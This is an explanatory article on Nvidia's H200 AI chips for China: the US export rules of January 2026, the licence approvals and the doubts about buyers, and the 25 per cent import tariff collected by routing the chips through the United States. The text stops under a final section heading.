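# Nvidia's H200 chips for China: the production halt and restart of March 2026

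## The H200 and the trade in AI chips with China before 2026

The H200 is a data-centre chip for artificial intelligence (AI) from the US company Nvidia. On 5 March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and had moved the factory capacity to Vera Rubin, its new platform for 2026; Reuters could not immediately verify the report. On 17 March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that Chinese customers had placed orders and that production was restarting. President Trump had approved the exports in December 2025, but Nvidia had yet to deliver any of the chips, according to Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026).

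Nvidia needed an export licence from the US government to sell the H200 in China, and the US government wanted a 25 per cent charge on the chips. The Chinese government had to let customers buy them, and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that makes the H200, needed spare production capacity. These conditions arose largely from three years of dispute over how much computing power US companies may sell to China. For most of 2024 and 2025, the dispute concerned a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20.

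### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To run the model, a computer multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the input, such as a question or a picture, and adds up the products, billions of times. An AI accelerator is a chip that does many of these calculations at once. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a kind of chip first used for computer games.

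Training is how a developer finds good weights for a model. The developer feeds text through the model in large batches, measures the errors, adjusts the weights and repeats, often for weeks. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory on a whole batch of text, so fetching takes little time and arithmetic takes most of it. A developer who wants to train a bigger model therefore looks first at how many operations a chip can do per second.

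Inference means running the finished model to produce answers, and it requires a different balance between computing power and memory. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank report critical of such sales, divides inference into two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole question at once, and computing power again limits the speed. In the second, decode, the chip produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and has to read the weights from memory again for each token. It does little arithmetic per read, so its processing units spend much of their time waiting. Decode speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory.

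A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of it to generate each token. The H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second, so a single user gets at most about 69 tokens a second. Doubling the chip's computing power would not raise that limit. An operator can serve many users with each pass through the weights, which makes better use of the arithmetic units, but the chip must then hold every user's conversation in memory, so memory capacity also matters.

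### The H200 and its relatives

Nvidia designs the H200, and other companies manufacture it. TSMC makes the processor, a piece of silicon called a logic die, on its 4-nanometre process. A step called advanced packaging joins the die and the six stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it into one unit. According to IFP, the H100 of 2022 used the same die with five stacks of older memory. The two chips therefore have the same computing power, but Nvidia lists the H200's memory at 141 gigabytes, nearly double the H100's capacity, with 1.4 times the bandwidth. In Nvidia's tests, the H200 ran Llama 2 70B, a model of the size in the example above, 1.9 times as fast as the H100.

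The buyers are mostly cloud companies and AI developers, who commonly install the chips in servers of eight and link the servers into clusters. Elon Musk's xAI had 50,000 H200s and 150,000 H100s in its Colossus fleet in June 2025, by IFP's count. The South China Morning Post reported that the most likely customers in China are the large cloud providers, including Alibaba.

The H20, H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. Blackwell came next, then Vera Rubin. The table compares the two Hopper chips most relevant here with the B200, a Blackwell chip. FP8 is a format that stores each number in eight bits. Total processing performance (TPP), calculated below, is the US government's measure of computing power.

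| Chip | FP8 computing power (trillion operations a second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2,368 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 15,832 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 36,000 |

Nvidia's page gives 3,958 for the H200 at FP8, twice the figure in the table. That number assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a regular pattern. The table uses the dense figure, which doesn't assume sparsity, because US export law uses dense figures. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* and Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* report the same specifications for the H20. The B200's speed and bandwidth are IFP's figures for an eight-chip server, divided by eight, and its memory is from Alpha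 One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*.

The H200 has 6.7 times the computing power of the H20 but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. It is therefore much faster for training but performs similarly in the decode stage of inference, at least with a model small enough to fit in the H20's memory.

It is harder to say how far the H200 lags behind Blackwell. Nvidia has advertised the GB200, a Blackwell product, as 30 times better at inference. IFP attributes a factor of 2 to comparing four-bit arithmetic on Blackwell with eight-bit arithmetic on the H200, which has no four-bit mode. It attributes another factor of 3.5 to networking, since Nvidia links 72 Blackwell chips closely together and only eight H200s. The Blackwell chip also costs more, which IFP counts as a factor of 2.5. Dividing 30 by all three factors gives Blackwell an advantage per dollar of about 1.7 times.

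The networking step is the weak one because it assumes that a buyer could link H200s in much larger groups, and Nvidia does not appear to sell equipment for that at present. Industry experts told IFP that in groups of eight, the H200 would be 2.5 to 5 times worse value at normal commercial speeds on large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. For training, IFP estimates that the H200 provides 70 per cent as much computing power per dollar as the B300, Blackwell's flagship. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips.

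### How US export law measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the office of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls and decides on licences. Its central measure for AI chips is TPP, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions a second. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count it as two operations in their datasheets, which explains the 2. In practice one can take the datasheet's figure for dense arithmetic and multiply it by the number of bits:

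H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The South China Morning Post reported that the investment research firm Bernstein also gives the H200 a score of 15,832. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter numbers. At 16 bits the H20 does 148 trillion operations a second, half its eight-bit rate, so its score is still 2,368. Where the formats give different scores, BIS uses the highest.

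That last provision can overstate the performance of newer chips. On IFP's server figures, the B300 scores 36,000 on eight-bit arithmetic and 54,000 on four-bit, but in late 2025 IFP found no evidence that leading developers were using the four-bit speed to train models. TPP also leaves out memory, and Nvidia's engineers used that omission when they designed the H20.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

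BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, under President Biden. It wanted to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance, and it argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons. The rule kept Nvidia's H100 and its older A100, a chip from 2020, out of the Chinese market. But it applied only to chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower links, the A800 and H800, and sold those to China.

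A year later BIS closed that route. The new rule dropped the test of link speed and kept the limit on computing power, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic die in square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could have got round the limit on computing power by buying more small chips.

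An exporter needs a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever the size of its die. A chip with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 needs one if its density is 1.6 or higher, and a chip with a TPP from 1,600 up to 2,400 needs one if its density is 3.2 or higher. BIS reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial, which means that it refused them unless there was an exceptional reason to approve. The H200, which Nvidia released in 2024, has a TPP more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

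Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the US export limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 is below 2,400, so the looser density limit of 3.2 applies. Nvidia started from the full Hopper die, about 814 square millimetres, and disabled a large part of it; Wccftech counts 41 per cent fewer cores than in the top version of the H100. Density is TPP divided by the area of the whole die, including the disabled parts, so the H20's is 2,368 divided by 814, or 2.9. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

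The thresholds did not limit memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could legally sell China the H20 with 4.0 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the banned H100. SemiAnalysis put the H20 more than 20 per cent ahead of the H100 in one kind of work, inference with language models. That is close to the ratio of the two bandwidths, as expected if most of the time goes to reading the model's weights from memory.

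The Biden administration did not object to such sales in principle. Its commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, except the best ones. The H20, priced at around $12,000, was due to enter mass production in the second quarter of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China* cites an analyst, Claus Aasholm, who put sales growth at 50 per cent a quarter. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made a million H20s that year, more than a quarter of the 3.5 million Hopper chips that IFP counted.

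### The H20 loses its market

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia warned investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In its results of 28 May, Nvidia (2025) booked a smaller charge of $4.538 billion for unsold H20s and supplies it had committed to buy. Nvidia's adjusted gross margin for the quarter was 61.0 per cent, and would have been 71.3 per cent without the charge.

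The loss was so large because the H20 had no market outside China, as management said in Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. Management also said that the government had allowed no grace period for selling the stock. Holding unsold H200s is less risky because customers in the United States and elsewhere use the same chip.

China once provided about a quarter of Nvidia's total revenue, including sales of gaming chips, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). Nvidia's May 2025 results allow a minimum estimate for the data-centre business alone. In the quarter to 27 April, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, or 12 per cent of its $39.1 billion data-centre revenue, although the licence requirement came 18 days before the quarter ended. The share would have been 17 per cent if Nvidia had been able to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s. For the following quarter, it expected to lose about $8 billion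 of H20 revenue and forecast total revenue of $45 billion.

The administration reversed itself in July, after Huang had lobbied hard and held meetings at the White House and in Beijing. Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences for the H20. In August, the government added the condition that it would take 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales, which Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, calls unprecedented. The same terms applied to the MI308 chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

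By then Beijing had become the obstacle. Chinese authorities warned companies against buying US chips, and by December 2025, IFP reported, regulators had banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another Nvidia chip with reduced performance, ostensibly to make Chinese companies use Chinese chips. IFP did not expect the same treatment for the H200, reasoning that China made nothing to match it and had not restricted it. But in early 2026 Beijing restricted purchases of the H200 as well, as Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026) reports.

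### The announcement of 8 December 2025

In November 2025 the Trump administration decided against exporting a version of Blackwell to China. The H200 was Nvidia's next most powerful chip. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD could sell its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026).

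This was a much larger step than the reversal on the H20. Nvidia had cut down the H20 to satisfy US limits, and the dispute of 2025 was about whether those limits were tight enough. The H200 was the best chip of the Hopper generation, and it was the same version that US companies bought. Bernstein estimated that it also outperformed every AI chip then on sale from a Chinese maker. TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025), published the next day, predicted that Chinese cloud providers and equipment makers would actively buy the chip while China's development of its own chips continued to accelerate. The announcement alone did not allow Nvidia to ship, because the presumption of denial stayed in force until January 2026, when BIS replaced it with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level.

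## What the US export licence required

The regulation implementing Trump's announcement came five weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it on 13 January 2026 in a press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), and it took effect on 15 January. The full text is BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

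Nvidia still needed a licence to sell H200s in China. To get case-by-case review instead of the presumption of denial, the exporter had to certify facts about its US sales, use of factory capacity and Chinese buyer. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, each with 17 minutes of extra paperwork, or 28.3 hours in all. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo later told CNBC that review and licensing had taken "more than half a year", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

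### Which chips and which buyers

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP, the US measure of computing power, is less than 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit applies to memory both inside and outside the chip's package. The 2023 thresholds did not include memory bandwidth.

The H200 passes both tests. Its TPP is 15,832, about 75 per cent of the limit, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second, about 74 per cent of the limit. A chip could therefore be almost a third faster than the H200 on both measures and still qualify, but the B200 exceeds both limits.

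The Bureau of Industry and Security adds in the rule's opening summary that the chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The amended regulations contain no such date, but their cap on exports, explained below, has a similar effect on new chips.

The policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for these neighbouring cases:

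- a shipment to China from a third country;
- a transfer of chips from one holder to another within China;
- a sale to a Chinese company's data centre outside China.

Alibaba could therefore apply for H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou on better terms than for one in Malaysia. The geographic limit also meant that Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and a direct shipment from there would count as an export from abroad. In the United States, a laboratory could test the chips and the government could collect its 25 per cent tariff.

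### Orders and factory capacity

In the application, the exporter must first report how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. It must also give the chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, the capacity of the memory in its package, peak power consumption and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with devices outside its package. If any specification has changed since the launch, the exporter must explain why.

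The exporter also certifies that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new order from a US customer for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. Nvidia would therefore break the condition if H200s for China held up a US order for Blackwell chips, even if every US buyer of H200s had received theirs on time.

The exporter also certifies that production for China will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users. (A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.) This is much harder to certify because it depends on what the foundry would have made instead and for whom. As BIS worded it, the condition also covers other companies' chips, including those AMD would have made for its US customers, and Nvidia cannot see AMD's orders. The condition is directly relevant to Nvidia's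 reported decision in March to move TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin.

### The 50 per cent cap

BIS also capped total exports of a chip to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the first US shipment to the date of the application.

If Nvidia has shipped 1,000,000 H200s to US customers when it applies, up to 500,000 may go to China. If the US total reaches 1,200,000 six months later, the ceiling for a new application is 600,000, including chips China has already received. China can therefore get at most a third of all the H200s that go to users in the two countries.

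The base for this calculation is cumulative, so an H200 delivered in 2024 still counts even if its owner has since scrapped it. The base leaves out chips that US companies bought for data centres abroad.

BIS described the cap in two different ways. In the preamble, the explanatory part of the rule, it counts units. In the operative text, which amends the regulations, it counts aggregate TPP, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the TPP of each. For identical chips the answer is the same:

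1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15.832 billion

Half of that is 7.916 billion

7.916 billion ÷ 15,832 = 500,000 chips

The two methods would give different limits if Nvidia sold China a slower version of a chip and BIS treated both versions as one product. Suppose Nvidia has shipped 100,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 in the United States, and the version for China has a TPP of 8,000. Nvidia could export 50,000 of the slower chips if the limit were measured in units, but 100,000 if it were measured in TPP, because each slower chip would use half as much of the allowance.

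That result may never arise in practice. The operative text compares exports with US shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities", as identified by their specifications. BIS could reasonably treat a slower version as a different product and count its US shipments separately. If Nvidia had made that version only for China, there would be no US shipments, so a limit of half that number would allow no exports.

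The same arithmetic applies to any chip that has not yet reached US customers, however weak it is. To use the January rule, a company must first sell the chip in the US, which rules out another chip made only for China, as the H20 was. The H200 was well placed because US companies had been buying it for more than a year.

### Who may use the chips

The remaining conditions mostly concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, may take part in the transaction. The exporter must also confirm that none of these parties will be able to use the chips remotely.

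BIS did not tie this condition to the Pentagon's separate list of alleged Chinese military companies. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD all received approvals and are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November. Some were added to it only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Inquisitr cites. Being listed is a reason to examine a buyer more closely, but it does not by itself show that the exporter's certification was false.

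Remote access comes up in four of the nine certifications, more than any other subject. Many of the likely buyers are cloud companies, which rent out computing power over a network, so the company that receives the chips may not be the one that uses them. BIS addressed this with several requirements:

The exporter must obtain and submit to BIS a description of the buyer's "know your customer" procedures, the checks the buyer uses to identify its own clients. BIS wrote in the preamble that the buyer will employ "rigorous" procedures, but the operative text requires only the description.

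The exporter has to list the intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of those places. For a Chinese cloud provider, that would be nearly every customer, and BIS made no exception for small customers.

A buyer or end user that rents out computing power must not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to an end user not disclosed in the licence, or without authorisation from BIS. It also must not give a military or blacklisted party direct or indirect remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

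The condition on weights is the broadest. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on other hardware, so BIS was trying to control the models trained on the chips as well as the chips themselves. Read literally, the condition would prevent a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s, since it could not know who would download them. Alibaba, which rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, would have to train those models on other chips or ask BIS for permission. A developer that does not rent out computing power would not face the same restriction, even if its model were more capable.

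These requirements apply only to chips exported under such a licence. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The Commerce Department first moved to close that route on 16 November 2026, when it issued an interim rule on leasing.

The exporter must also describe the physical security at the site where the chips will run, though BIS set no minimum standard for that security in the rule.

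### Testing in a US laboratory

An independent laboratory must review each shipment before it leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the laboratory may test a representative sample instead of every chip, provided that it chooses the sample itself. The laboratory confirms that the chip's total processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than those stated in the licence application. The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS.

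The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not have a Chinese parent company or a financial stake in any party to the sale, and it may earn nothing from the export beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. An exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until the exporter names a replacement.

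These tests guard only against a company shipping a faster chip under the H200's name or changing the specifications after BIS has approved them. They provide no information about the buyer, but they are the only step in which someone other than the exporter, the buyer or the government examines the chips before delivery.

BIS can consider an application before the applicant has completed all the certifications, if the applicant commits to submitting them before export. An approved licence therefore does not prove that the exporter has already met every condition.

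### How many licences BIS issued

In February Nvidia said the US had approved "small amounts" of H200s. On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In March Huang said Nvidia had licences for "many customers".

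Reuters reported on 14 May that the US had cleared roughly ten companies to buy the H200, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. They included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, along with distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. BIS later licensed a broader group of buyers, according to Li (2026), *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, published in July. By November, the *New York Times* had counted about two dozen licensed companies, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the newspaper's investigation.

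Press reports give two different ceilings for each customer. The May Reuters report, which relied on three people briefed on the licences, put it at 75,000 H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), an August article about deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, says the allowance is "understood to be" 100,000, but the origin of that figure is unclear.

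Official records offer a partial check. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish information about the licence applications, a step that US export law allows when secrecy would be against the national interest. The records cover chips from Nvidia and AMD together, for the period from December 2025 to May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives the approvals for four buyers:

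| Buyer | Chips approved, Nvidia and AMD |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

Alibaba's approval matches the lower ceiling of 75,000. Tencent's is twice as high, but it includes subsidiaries, so the ceiling may apply to each licensed entity rather than to the whole group. Some of Tencent's chips may also have come from AMD. None of the four figures suggests a ceiling of 100,000. BIS may have raised the limit after May, but the current evidence better supports 75,000.

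Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000 of them (26 per cent), according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved total was much larger than the talk of "small amounts" suggested.

Under the 50 per cent cap, Nvidia and AMD would together have needed US shipments of about 1.76 million chips of the same models to export all the approved chips, and 6.8 million to export everything in the applications. IFP counted 3.5 million Hopper chips of all kinds for 2024, including H20s for China. Shipments in 2025 would raise the base, but if the applications did not overlap, it is doubtful that BIS could have approved them all under the cap.

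An approval was only permission to ship, and the U.S. records label their entries "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who oversees BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

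### How BIS handled the applications

Under the rule, BIS and other reviewing agencies decide each case from the exporter's records. In November 2026 the news outlet The Information reported, in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Kessler had pushed staff in the preceding months to speed up approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relates that, according to two of those people, he told staff in some cases to approve exports over the objections of other departments.

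The sources are anonymous, and The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's article, had not verified the account. The account may also concern different licences from those in the House records, which end in May. In a November article, "recent months" would more naturally mean the summer and autumn.

When the committee released the House records, a BIS spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals, and that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies", Inquisitr reports. The statement does not settle whether Kessler overrode anyone, because an agency can consult other departments and then go ahead despite their objections, which is what The Information's sources described. Speaking for Nvidia, Rizzo defended the process, saying that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Treasury Secretary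 Scott Bessent said after the release that no further restrictions on Nvidia's exports to China were needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, saw the approval rate of about one chip in four as evidence of restraint. "It doesn't sound to me like they're approving everything they got willy nilly," Rasgon told CNBC. But the rate is weak evidence of the review's quality, because a company that expects cuts can ask for more. It is also little help in judging how closely BIS looked at any particular buyer.

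Critics focused on the buyers. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny". Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list had received more than 30 per cent of the chips sent to China. The four companies in the table account for 31 per cent of total approvals, not of deliveries. McGuire also doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out a serious national-security review.

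The committee also said that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion (the chips ending up with someone other than the stated user) as "low". Companies that want approval could be expected to give such ratings, and identical ratings would have done little to help officials tell safe buyers from risky ones.

### What BIS can check after delivery

BIS wrote in the rule that it would "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, using any methods it considered appropriate, but how much it can confirm depends on where the evidence is.

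| Condition | Where the evidence is | Can BIS verify it after delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent cap | Sales and export records in the United States | Yes |
| No delay to US orders | The exporter's order book and its US customers | Largely |
| No diversion of foundry capacity | Production plans at TSMC and orders from its other customers | In part |
| Chip specifications | The US laboratory's certificate and the exporter's stock | Yes; BIS has the certificate before export |
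| No blacklisted or military buyer | Company registers and the buyer's own records | Identity often, actual use rarely |
| Customer screening and remote users | The buyer's customer records | No, it depends on the buyer's word |
| Limits on model weights | The buyer's computers | No, unless a transfer becomes public |
| Physical security | The buyer's premises | Only with a visit |

The conditions that protect US customers are easier to enforce because Nvidia is a US company, and BIS can ask for its sales records years later. The conditions meant to keep the chips away from the Chinese military depend mostly on records that a Chinese company holds in China. Nvidia collects the buyer's answers and passes them on, but has little means of checking them.

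Transfers of model weights are the hardest to police, because a buyer can copy the file without moving a chip. If a company published a model, BIS would know about the transfer but would still have to establish that the company had trained it on licensed H200s. A private transfer to another Chinese company might leave no trace outside the two firms. The January rule neither gives BIS a right to enter the buyer's data centre nor requires the chips to transmit their location.

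A buyer's identity should be much easier to check, and BIS can check it before approving a licence. The *New York Times* tried to check New Matrix, a company that the Commerce Department had licensed to build H200s into servers. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish version of the newspaper's article, reported that the offices of licensed companies were empty. A Taiwanese account, *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), describes the visit to New Matrix's registered address, an industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. The reporters found a vacant building with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it.

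The company was about 17 months old. Chinese company records linked its owners to a private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024, which HardverFokusz.hu identifies as Wise Road. The other company, Maginfra, shared patents and staff with Inspur, a server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. Neither company answered CNBC's requests for comment.

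Two analysts thought that New Matrix might be a front for businesses connected to the blacklisted fund. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House committee, called both companies "fake". The empty office and shared patent show that BIS had reason to ask more questions before issuing a licence, but they do not prove that the companies were fake or that any chips were diverted. Reporters found this evidence through public records and a visit to the address.

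The New Matrix case also shows a gap in the conditions themselves. New Matrix was to assemble servers, so it would be an intermediary if another company was to run them. BIS required descriptions of customer screening and physical security only for the "ultimate consignee", the final recipient of the chips. The exporter must confirm that no party to the sale is on the Entity List, but New Matrix could pass that test under its own name even if its owners had ties to a listed fund.

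## How Washington collected 25 per cent

In December 2025 Trump said the US government would receive 25 per cent in return for letting Nvidia sell the H200 to China, but did not say 25 per cent of what. The White House said it would collect the money as a tariff when the chips entered the United States from Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

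A direct charge would have faced two legal bans. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for export licences. House members had raised both objections to the earlier 15 per cent deal on the H20 in a letter (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025). An import duty might avoid both bans, but chips going from Taiwan to China would not normally enter the United States.

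### The detour through the United States

Under the export rules of January 2026, BIS offered case-by-case review only for exports from US territory, so every chip had to pass through the United States, even if the US laboratory tested only a sample.

Trump imposed the 25 per cent charge in Proclamation 11002, which he signed on 14 January. The charge took effect on 15 January, the same day as the BIS rule, which did not mention it.

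The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that it is "widely accepted" that the purpose of the US testing is to let the government collect its 25 per cent. The tests also guard against mislabelled chips, but a US-owned laboratory in Taiwan could presumably have done them without the chips being imported into the United States.

### What the proclamation taxes

Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the commerce secretary finds that they threaten national security. The Commerce Department opened an investigation of semiconductors in April 2025 and gave Trump its report on 22 December, two weeks after he had announced the 25 per cent.

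The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), summarises the report's main finding that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs. The commerce secretary recommended an immediate 25 per cent tariff on a "very narrow category" of chips, and broader tariffs after trade negotiations.

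The duty is a percentage of the value of the goods. It covers products in three customs categories for computers and their parts, if they contain a logic chip whose performance falls within one of two bands in the Annex:

| | Total processing performance (TPP) | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| First band | above 14,000, below 17,500 | above 4,500, below 5,000 |
| Second band | above 20,800, below 21,100 | above 5,800, below 6,200 |
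| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |

The H200 falls in the first band. The second presumably covers AMD's MI325X, since the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* gives those two chips as its examples.

The bands are narrow enough to exclude chips similar to the H200. The H100 has the same TPP, but its memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes a second is well below the band. It is also within the BIS limits for case-by-case review. As the two documents are worded, Nvidia could have applied to send H100s to China and owed nothing under the proclamation. The B200 is above both bands, with a TPP of 36,000 and memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second.

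The duty also applies to servers containing H200s. The Annex does not limit it to the value of the chips inside, so the duty on a server could be higher than the duty on its chips alone.

### Why the duty falls mainly on chips for China

An H200 that enters the United States pays no duty under the proclamation if it is for one of these uses:

- a US data centre, which the Annex defines as a facility needing more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work;
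- repairs or replacements in the United States;
- research and development in the United States;
- a start-up, meaning an "emerging growth company" under US securities law;
- consumer products outside data centres, including gaming, workstations and cars;
- civil industry outside data centres, such as factory robots;
- the US public sector.

The commerce secretary can exempt other uses that strengthen the US technology supply chain.

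Some domestic buyers could still owe the duty. A large, established company that put H200s in a small data centre would not meet the 100-megawatt definition, and might not fit any other category. The Congressional Research Service therefore found it unclear whether the duty would apply to any chips for domestic use. The law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), judged the tariff "unlikely to apply" to chips that stay in the country.

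H200s for customers in Europe or Malaysia can ship directly from Taiwan without passing through US customs. Chips for China are the only large group that must enter the United States and does not qualify as being for domestic use.

Import figures fit this reading. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers paid little or none of the duty on $143.2 billion of computer processing units brought into the country in the first half of 2026. Hsiao attributes this to the exemption for data centres, but that can be only part of the explanation, because most of the AI systems Nvidia now ships use Blackwell chips, and the B200, at least, would be outside the tariff even without an exemption.

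The proclamation also rules out drawback, the procedure under which US customs normally refunds import duties when the importer re-exports the goods. With drawback, Nvidia could have reclaimed the duty when the chips left for China.

The proclamation also deals with foreign trade zones, sites on US soil where companies can store or process goods before they formally enter the US market. Covered chips admitted to a zone must have "privileged foreign status", which fixes their customs treatment on admission. The duty is due only when the chips are "entered for consumption", the customs term for formal entry into the market. The wording seems to leave open whether a company could test chips inside a zone and export them without making that entry. Nvidia evidently did not expect to avoid the duty this way, since it told investors in the management's discussion section of its annual report that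 any H200 shipped under the programme would be subject to the tariff.

### The duty on one chip

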